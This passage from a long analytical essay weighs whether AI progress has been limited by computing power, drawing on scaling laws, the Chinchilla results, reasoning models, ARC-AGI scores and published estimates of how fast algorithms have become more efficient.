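Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method in 2021. He argued that the amount of computation AI needs depends on the algorithm, so nobody can use the brain's requirement to predict what a very different program will need or when somebody will write it. He compared the method to noticing that a brain uses 20 watts and predicting human-level AI for the year engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also expected inventions that no steady rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as building an aeroplane went from impossible in 1900 to routine by 1920.

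Chess supports him on the central point, since later software played at Kasparov's level with a tiny fraction of Deep Blue's computing power. Nobody could have studied Kasparov's brain and worked out how much computing power either Deep Blue or the later software would need.

Carlsmith's report contains a partial reply, because he never treated the brain as a minimum. If a brain manages with 10^15 FLOP per second, that much is enough for some program, whatever other programs need. This helps someone judge whether AI is feasible on a given computer, but it does not show how long people will take to find the program. Cotra's defenders can add that her forecast included better algorithms and used widely different computing requirements because she did not trust any one of them.

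Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026, and that progress had mostly followed measurable trends in compute. He counts only one break since Cotra's forecast, around 2024, when models began to use much more compute while answering, and he thinks it was too small to undermine her method. He credits Yudkowsky with predicting that AI would arrive sooner than Cotra forecast, either through deep learning or through something quicker that researchers would find if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s. Cotra's date does now look too late, but so far that is because deep learning itself moved faster.

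Steady trends show that more compute kept improving the models, but not how much is enough for human-level AI, which the brain comparison was supposed to estimate. As Kurzweil saw, how much an error in that estimate matters depends on how fast compute grows. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, being wrong by a factor of a hundred shifts the date of human-level AI by about two years. Carlsmith's figures run from 10^13 to 10^21, and if the training requirement rises in step with them, the full range shifts the date by about eight years, or fourteen at the 3.6-fold annual growth that Cotra expected.

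## What scaling up has and has not achieved

The clearest measurements of the effect of extra compute come from language models, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes. They score each model by its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, and researchers average this over a large sample of text. A loss of 2 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 13.5 per cent.

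### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law, in which each doubling of an input cuts the loss by the same percentage. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss of a model with N parameters was

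L(N) = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters therefore cut the loss by about 5 per cent. The exponent for training compute was 0.05, so ten times more compute cut the loss by 11 per cent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times more compute. The layout of the transformer mattered much less than its size. A network with six wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of GPT-2's 48-layer design.

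Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. For ten times the compute, they recommended 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as many training tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the size of the steps in gradient descent, which training programs reduce gradually over a run. Kaplan's group had scheduled this reduction over the same long run for every model, so a model measured partway through had not yet taken its final small steps. This made short training look worse than it was.

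Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule against Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent and Gopher 60.0. Developers had been wasting compute on oversized models, and they could correct this without faster chips. But finding the rule took hundreds of training runs, which fits Moravec's argument that powerful computers help researchers discover better methods.

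### What ten times more compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a text will continue. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the experiments.

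The published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Its constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected formula agrees with Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Training compute is about 6ND, or three times the 2ND needed to run the model on the same text. Chinchilla therefore needed 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. With ten times as much, a developer following the equal-growth rule would multiply both parameters and tokens by √10, or about 3.16. The corrected formula gives these losses:

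| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 10 times more | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.0546 | 0.0493 | 1.9211 |
| 100 times more | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The first tenfold increase in compute lowers the total loss by 2.7 per cent and raises the typical probability of the right token from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent. Most of the remaining loss is the floor of 1.8172, which no model can remove. The same increase eliminates a third of the loss above that floor.

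The formula also shows that extra parameters can make up for scarce text only up to a point. With the text fixed at 1.4 trillion tokens, even an infinitely large model could not get below a loss of 1.892. A developer who increased parameters and text together would reach that loss with about 60 times Chinchilla's compute.

These figures become less reliable for much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that a formula of this kind fit the original experiments well, but its predictions for larger models became less accurate the more their compute exceeded that of those experiments.

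### Why loss does not predict abilities

The formula does not give the loss at which a model can write a working program or check a proof. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's typical probability of getting it right rises from 1 to 90 per cent. The model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the reduction from the tenfold increase in compute.

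Gradual improvement on individual steps can produce sudden improvement on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time completes a 20-step task without error about 12 per cent of the time. If its accuracy on each step rises to 99 per cent, it completes the task without error about 82 per cent of the time.

A model with a lower loss can even score worse on some tests. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every collection Hoffmann and colleagues tried, but did worse on four of the 57 exam subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic. Kaplan and colleagues had shown that loss on one kind of text closely tracks loss on other kinds. That finding is much narrower than a forecast of what models will be able to do.

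### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI came close to testing the effect of size alone when it enlarged GPT-2 into GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes GPT-3, which has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2 but 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The main design change was that some layers compared each token with only some of the earlier ones, which reduces computation.

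| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3, without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Penn Treebank, a sample of text (lower is better) | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Perplexity on the last word of a passage (lower is better) | 8.6 | 3.0 |
| Questions about a conversation, score out of 100 | 55 | 81.5 |
| Factual questions from Natural Questions | 4% | 14.6% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens.

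GPT-3 could also pick up a task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) notes that GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. With examples, GPT-3's score on Natural Questions rose to 29.9 per cent. In Brown and colleagues' own series of models, examples of a task that involved guessing the last word of a passage lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 per cent but raised GPT-3's by 10.

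Earlier in 2020, other researchers had also used the last-word test, in which a model predicts the final word of a passage, to argue against scaling. They noted that doubling a model's size had improved the best score by only 1.5 per cent, and concluded that much more hardware and data were "not the path forward". GPT-3 then beat the record by 8 points without examples in its prompt and by 18 with them.

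GPT-3 differed from GPT-2 in its training data as well as its size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that GPT-2 was trained on 40 gigabytes of text and GPT-3 on 570. OpenAI also filtered web pages for quality and gave books and Wikipedia more weight in training than their size alone would have given them. The eight models in the GPT-3 series, from 125 million parameters upwards, offer a better comparison because they all trained on 300 billion tokens. Their average score across 42 tests rose steadily with size.

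With the transformer and a large collection of text available, spending more on compute in 2020 produced abilities that nobody had programmed. This is the strongest evidence in the history of deep learning that compute was the binding constraint. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, and Brown and colleagues could not tell from the loss which tests those would be.

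### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Each new generation of GPT used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the last until GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, and still beat it at many useful tasks, such as coding. OpenAI has not published either model's total, so the compute comparison is an outside estimate.

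GPT-4.5 was a product of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it was a disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer for its article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from its rival Anthropic.

Larger models kept improving at about the expected rate, which suggests that the scaling laws had not failed. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow used eight versions of Meta's Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to estimate how test scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, which used ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, scored on that trend or slightly above it. However, developers had found a cheaper way to improve models.

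The cheaper way was post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned to predict text. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used a hundred times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. New methods then let them get the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's example, a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that costs $20 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies from test to test, but at Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, hardware would take more than three years to improve tenfold.

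### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

The new methods relied on reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results instead of showing it what to do. The model writes an attempt at a mathematics or programming problem, and a checking program tests the final answer. Training then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way also write much longer reasoning before they answer. An answer that needs 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as much inference compute as one that needs 100.

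The effect shows most clearly on ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet designed to measure how well a program handles unfamiliar problems. In the first version, the program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The third version uses small games without instructions, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (Chollet, 2024) reports the early scores. ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, published the later ones in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026).

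| Date | Model | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 5% |
| December 2024 | o3 | ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% |
| December 2024 | o3, with 172 times more compute per puzzle | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 97.5% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% |

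Over four years, larger models had raised the score on the first test by five points. OpenAI's o3, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, raised it by about 70 more within the year. OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public practice puzzles, which probably helped, but the puzzles used for scoring were different.

The scores on the third test are harder to interpret. They rose from almost nothing to more than 60 per cent in six months, but the developers changed the models' size, training and reasoning at the same time. The software around a model also affects scores a great deal. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with tools OpenAI had designed to manage its memory.

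### Whether reasoning is only another use of compute

A defender of the hardware-bottleneck thesis can reply that these methods work by using more compute. Reinforcement learning needs a huge number of attempts, and longer reasoning uses more compute for every answer. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy in mathematics rose steadily with both kinds of compute. On this view, developers just moved their compute to where it helped more.

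Reinforcement learning seems to depend on earlier spending on larger models, because it can reward only the attempts that succeed. If a weak model solves a problem once in a million tries, it learns almost nothing from training. A larger model that succeeds once in ten tries produces many successes to reward. The same method might therefore have achieved little with GPT-2.

But the compute had no such effect until people found the method. Spending o3's budget on making GPT-4o slightly larger would have moved it a little further along the old trend. The o3 results separate the effects of method and compute fairly well. Moving from GPT-4o to the lower-compute version of o3 added about 70 points, and using 172 times more compute on each puzzle then added 12. This comparison understates the effect of compute, since even the lower-compute version did far more calculation per puzzle than GPT-4o.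 Still, once a program reasons well, more reasoning brings sharply diminishing returns.

A new method can also use little compute at first and much more later. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing compute for this kind of training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of the compute used for pre-training, it would reach the same amount after eight months, and further increases would require more chips. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

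Searching for the method also took compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments rather than final training runs or serving customers. Epoch AI also thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 is therefore evidence against the idea that the largest training run produces the best model, but not against the idea that a developer with more compute has an advantage.

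### The dispute over the limits of scaling

Ilya Sutskever helped build both AlexNet and GPT-3, and later left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thought the field was now returning to research, "just with big computers". He said a hundred times more compute would make a difference, but he did not believe it would transform everything.

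His two main reasons were that the text available for pre-training is finite and that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". A teenager learns to drive in about ten hours, while a model that has practised every known competitive programming problem may still reintroduce a bug it has just fixed. People also learn mathematics and programming quickly, although evolution cannot have prepared them for either. Sutskever took this as a sign that human brains use a better learning principle that researchers have yet to reproduce. He allowed that neurons might do more calculation than most people think, which would favour the hardware thesis.

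Sutskever said that people in the 1990s had good ideas but could demonstrate them only on a tiny scale, which convinced nobody, "so the bottleneck was compute". He thought compute was no longer obviously the bottleneck, because the first transformers had needed at most 64 graphics chips, equal to about two in 2025. Patel objected that the transformer became famous only after people had tested it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever has a commercial interest in the answer, because his company had raised $3 billion, much less than its rivals, and needs ideas to matter more than size. According to The Decoder (2025), he later added that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

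Sara Hooker, a former head of the research group Cohere Labs, argues in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that the link between compute and performance has become highly uncertain. According to Dubach's summary in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, her evidence includes two years of submissions to a public leaderboard, on which small models increasingly beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 22 times as many parameters.

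Comparing only the number of parameters exaggerates this gap. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the 6ND rule, Llama-3 8B took about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, though it has only about a twenty-second of the parameters. Even so, the result shows that better methods and data can outweigh extra compute. Extra compute still helps, since a larger Llama trained in the same way beats the smaller one.

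*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that, because of diminishing returns, even companies whose compute grows exponentially faster than everyone else's will eventually have little advantage in what their models can do. The falling gains in the table for Chinchilla illustrate these diminishing returns. But the paper assumes that developers will keep training models to predict the next token of the same kind of text, and reinforcement learning trains them for a different goal.

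*For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quoted Yann LeCun in September as saying that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that a machine has to learn how the physical world behaves, and that text only partly describes this.

People who think scaling still works can point to the results of 2026. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives the model of that name 167 points on an index that combines many tests. GPT-5 had scored 150 thirteen months earlier, so the best models were improving slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI had measured since September 2024. On the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra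 scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected and slightly smaller set of these problems.

Progress did not stall, so anyone who took "the end of scaling" to mean that it would was wrong. Sutskever and LeCun had claimed instead that something would still be missing when scaling ended, and high test scores cannot easily refute that. The ARC-AGI-3 results come closest to refuting it, because the test was meant to measure quick learning in unfamiliar situations, where Sutskever thought models were weakest. In support of their claim, Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI gave its research agents.

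### What remains of the sufficient reading

The simplest version of the view that faster computers are enough is that developers need only make an existing program larger. This looked plausible after GPT-3 but doubtful after GPT-4.5. By 2024, developers were getting much more improvement per dollar from a new kind of training than from larger models.

Moravec's version is weaker because it allows researchers time to find the missing methods by trial and error. If the required compute is what OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022, the ten-year limit ends in 2032.

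Reinforcement learning for reasoning looks like the kind of discovery he had in mind. Its parts were old, since AlphaGo had used reinforcement learning in 2016. OpenAI combined them with a large language model within two years of training GPT-4, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method four months after the resulting model, o1, appeared. Both companies developed similar methods soon after the hardware allowed it, so the idea was probably not very hard to find.

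However, the method also needs problems whose answers a program can check, and faster chips do not supply them. People have to choose these problems, and Sutskever said that AI companies had whole teams building new ones. This works well for mathematics and code, but nobody has an automatic check for a good business decision or a sound legal strategy. The sufficient reading could still prove right by 2032 if models learn to handle such work from practice on checkable problems. If they need Sutskever's missing principle of learning, defenders of the sufficient reading will have to show that ordinary research on large computers was enough to find it.

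## Measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

Training models to reason cut the pre-training compute they needed for a given result to about a tenth. Researchers call such a saving a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for the same result. If an old method needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain test score and a new one needs 20, the gain is five. Several groups have tried to estimate the total gain over the past decade, and one estimate is 22,000. That number could support the view that AI was held back by a lack of ideas rather than chips, so it matters how researchers arrived at it.

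The gain from a new training method may depend on the size of the training run. Suppose a model trained by the old method with compute C performs as well as one trained by the new method with compute C/f(C). Then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain at that scale. A single number is enough to describe the gain only if f is constant. If f grows with C, the method is a scale-dependent improvement, and a figure for the gain means little without the size of the run. Most published estimates assume that f is constant.

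### Measurements before language models

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Grace (2013) found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. The domains were SAT solvers (programs that test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once), chess and Go, physics simulations, factoring, mixed integer programming, and some forms of machine learning (MIRI, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*).

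For chess and Go, she estimated software's contribution indirectly, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) explain in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. She estimated how many rating points a doubling of hardware added and attributed the remaining gains to software. She also thought her figures were probably optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast. At the time, according to AI Impacts, machine learning's gains in accuracy had been diminishing steeply for decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up.

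The largest gains came from mixed integer programming, a kind of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. On 1,892 practical problems, successive versions of commercial software became about 500,000 times faster in 20 years on the same hardware, while Moore's Law gave a speedup of about 1,500 times. Hernandez and Brown point out that the man who ran this comparison headed a company that sold such software.

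*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on SAT solvers that is close to the test Christiano wanted for chess. Researchers ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better programs helped about as much as twenty years of better machines.

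### AlexNet with 44 times less compute

Hernandez and Brown, who both worked at OpenAI, measured the efficiency gain in photograph recognition by training public versions of networks published between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet's accuracy. In their run, AlexNet's five guesses included the right answer for 79.1 per cent of photographs. They calculated the total computation each network needed by multiplying its computation per photograph by the number of photographs it had processed when it reached that accuracy.

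The compute required to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, halving every 16 months. Moore's Law gave a factor of 11 over the same period. EfficientNet, the best network of 2019, needed 22 times fewer passes through the training photographs than AlexNet and half as much calculation on each pass.

Small choices changed the measured gain considerably. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the training step size shrank over a run, which often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient.

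A more serious limitation is that the count starts with AlexNet. No earlier program had reached its accuracy, so researchers cannot measure how much compute AlexNet's own methods saved. Hernandez and Brown suspected that such first-time savings are often far larger than the measurable ones, so figures like 44 may leave out the ideas that mattered most. They guessed that enlarging DQN, an early program that learned to play video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken a thousand times more compute. If an old method levels off below the target score, no amount of compute is enough and the gain has no finite value.

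### Halving every eight months

For language models, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to published results. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had scored on the same samples of text, and they started from Hoffmann's scaling law. They supposed that better methods act like a yearly bonus on both parameters (N) and training tokens (D):

effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

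Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates, a and b, add up, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. The best fit gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that pace, methods would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023, while physical compute grew about a millionfold.

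Epoch AI used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to estimate how much each factor contributed to lower loss. The technique adds the factors in every possible order and averages the improvement each one brings when it is added. Larger models and more data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the reduction in loss, and better algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent. The transformer alone had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals almost two years of progress at the usual pace, and Epoch AI estimates that Hoffmann's rule for balancing parameters and text was worth a further 8 to 16 months.

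Ho and colleagues called the figure of 22,000 a naive extrapolation. No two models in their collection differed in efficiency by nearly that much. They also warned that some new methods help little or not at all in small models, and that their formula could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text.

Kurzweil guessed in 2001 that software productivity doubled every six years, but he was measuring the labour of writing programs, not the compute needed to run them. In his reply to Lanier, published by Edge, he said that his teams of three or four people achieved in a few months what a dozen or more might have needed over a year to do 25 years earlier. Better programming tools can save months of work without making the finished program run any faster, and a better network design can save enormous amounts of compute while taking just as long to write. So the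 later finding that compute requirements halved every eight months, a rate nine times as fast, does not show that he was too pessimistic about software.

### Estimates from late 2025 and 2026

More recent estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 tests into one scale of capability, which let them compare models that had no tests in common. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when the method stays the same. They then attributed the rest of the historical rise to better software, which here includes data.

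The central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 6 each year, but this depended heavily on which model family was used. Llama 2 implied a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20. The Llama 3.1 figure was higher because extra compute had improved those models less, so software had to account for more of the historical rise in capability.

A 2026 newsletter from Epoch AI, by a co-author of the 2024 paper, collects other estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker and one by Aaron Scher:

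| Estimate | Yearly reduction in training compute for the same result | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 times | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, most efficient models | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | 10 times | 2 to 50 |

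The 2024 range is wider than the original because it uses updated data. The last two rows are personal judgements with 80 per cent ranges.

The estimates vary partly because developers publish so little about training compute. Some rest on a handful of models, and a single unusual pair can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Repeated every month, that fivefold gain would imply a rate of 5^12, or 244 million, a year. Whitfill pointed out a different weakness in the 2024 estimate. It assumes that all laboratories in a given year have equally good methods, which is false and could make the result up to nine times too high.

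The newsletter's own guess that efficiency grows tenfold a year seems too high. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Yet both models are transformers, and the differences in their design do not look large enough to account for a million-fold gain.

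Better data may explain part of these gains. Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that data accounts for most of the progress in pre-training. Developers also train small models on text written by large ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the large model's abilities and took 3 per cent of the compute. Whoever trains the small model does save compute, but the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the large one, so some of the apparent improvement in software comes from hardware that someone else used.

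### Retraining GPT-2 for $73

GPT-2 offers a simpler check because its training cost is roughly known. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training it for a week on 32 of Google's AI chips. By early 2026, Karpathy's nanochat, a small public training program, had produced a model for $73 that matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The training took three hours on one machine with eight graphics chips. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or by half every nine months.

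*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post of February 2026, suggests that the 600 might be the product of four factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the program more closely to the chips, and 8 from better training text. Only the hardware factor comes from a measured trend. Its writer, who has never trained a language model, presents the rest as a plausible story. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat learned from carefully selected educational pages, which is bound to help on tests of knowledge.

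On that breakdown, learning algorithms improved about 26 per cent a year, far less than any estimate in the table. But GPT-2 was small by later standards, so the figure is weak evidence about gains that appear only in large models.

### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues looked for the factor of 22,000 in experiments. They began with ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one part of the network with an older version, retrained the network, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss.

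| Newer method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a refined form of gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which marks each token's position in the text | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer response curve for the units | 1.17 |
| Different schedules for shrinking the training steps | less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues also compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before 2017. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of what came before. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from replacing the LSTM, predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The newer parts suit one another, so swapping an old part into a modern network does more harm than it would in an old network. Gundlach and colleagues compare this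 to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T.

Three other improvements were hard to test at this size, so the researchers took rough figures from other people's work. Mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only part of the network, add a factor of about 2, better data about 3, and better ways of cutting text into tokens about 1.6. All the improvements together could account for a factor of 76 in small models, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained.

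They found most of it by training LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. Loss followed a power law in compute C for both, above a floor of 1.9:

LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

Transformer: loss = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows that every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies its efficiency advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match transformers that predicted text badly and 29 times as much to match better ones. A transformer with four parts reverted to older versions had an exponent of 0.089, nearly the same as the modern one's, so the later refinements made little difference to how the design scales.

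Switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's also matters more in large runs. The two rules give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's group tested, but at larger sizes Kaplan's rule wastes a growing share of the compute.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
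|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. A factor of 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000 remains unexplained, and better data or many small improvements might account for it. With 10^16 FLOP of training compute, the total gain is only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that ten years of Moore's Law would provide.

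The measured yearly rate of progress depends on the baseline. Notable models used about 4.1 times more compute each year, and a modern transformer's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows with compute. Measured against an LSTM, the same transformer design therefore seems to become 63 per cent more efficient every year, even if nobody invents anything. Measured against an ordinary transformer, its gain stays at a factor of 2, which comes from its mixture-of-experts design, so the rate of progress is zero.

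### The extrapolation from small models

The study's largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, and drawing conclusions about 2023 models from them meant "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude."

Over that distance, a small error in the exponents becomes a large one in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total. They also acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. However, their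 exponent for transformers agrees with one from an independent study.

The study stops in 2023, and scale dependence explains later progress less well. According to the newsletter, models had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which points to better data instead. The experiments are strong evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, but the 88 per cent figure is much less certain.

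### Dividing the credit

Even perfect measurements would not settle what percentage of progress came from compute. Take an invented case, and measure each result by how many factors of ten of extra compute the old method would have needed to get there from a small run:

| | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Small run | 0 | 1 |
| Large run | 7 | 11 |

The field starts at the top left and ends at the bottom right, a gain of 11. If we count the larger computers first, they add 7 and the new method adds 4, so compute gets 64 per cent of the credit. If we count the new method first, it adds 1 and the larger computers add 10, so compute gets 91 per cent, even though the outcome is the same. A Shapley average gives 8.5 to compute and 2.5 to the method, or 77 and 23 per cent, but that is a convention for sharing the credit and does not establish a true split.

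Three of the 11 factors of ten appear only when the field has both the new method and the large computers, so they cannot be credited to either one alone.

It is still possible to calculate what would have happened without each advance. In this example, the field would have reached 1 instead of 11 without the larger computers, a loss of 10. Without the new method, it would have reached 7, a loss of 4. The losses add up to 14, more than the whole gain, so they can't be converted into percentage shares of it. Compute contributes more in either order, but the ratio is ten to one if the method is added first and less than two to one if compute is added first. With other numbers, the order could determine which contributes more.

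### Efficiency gains as evidence against the thesis

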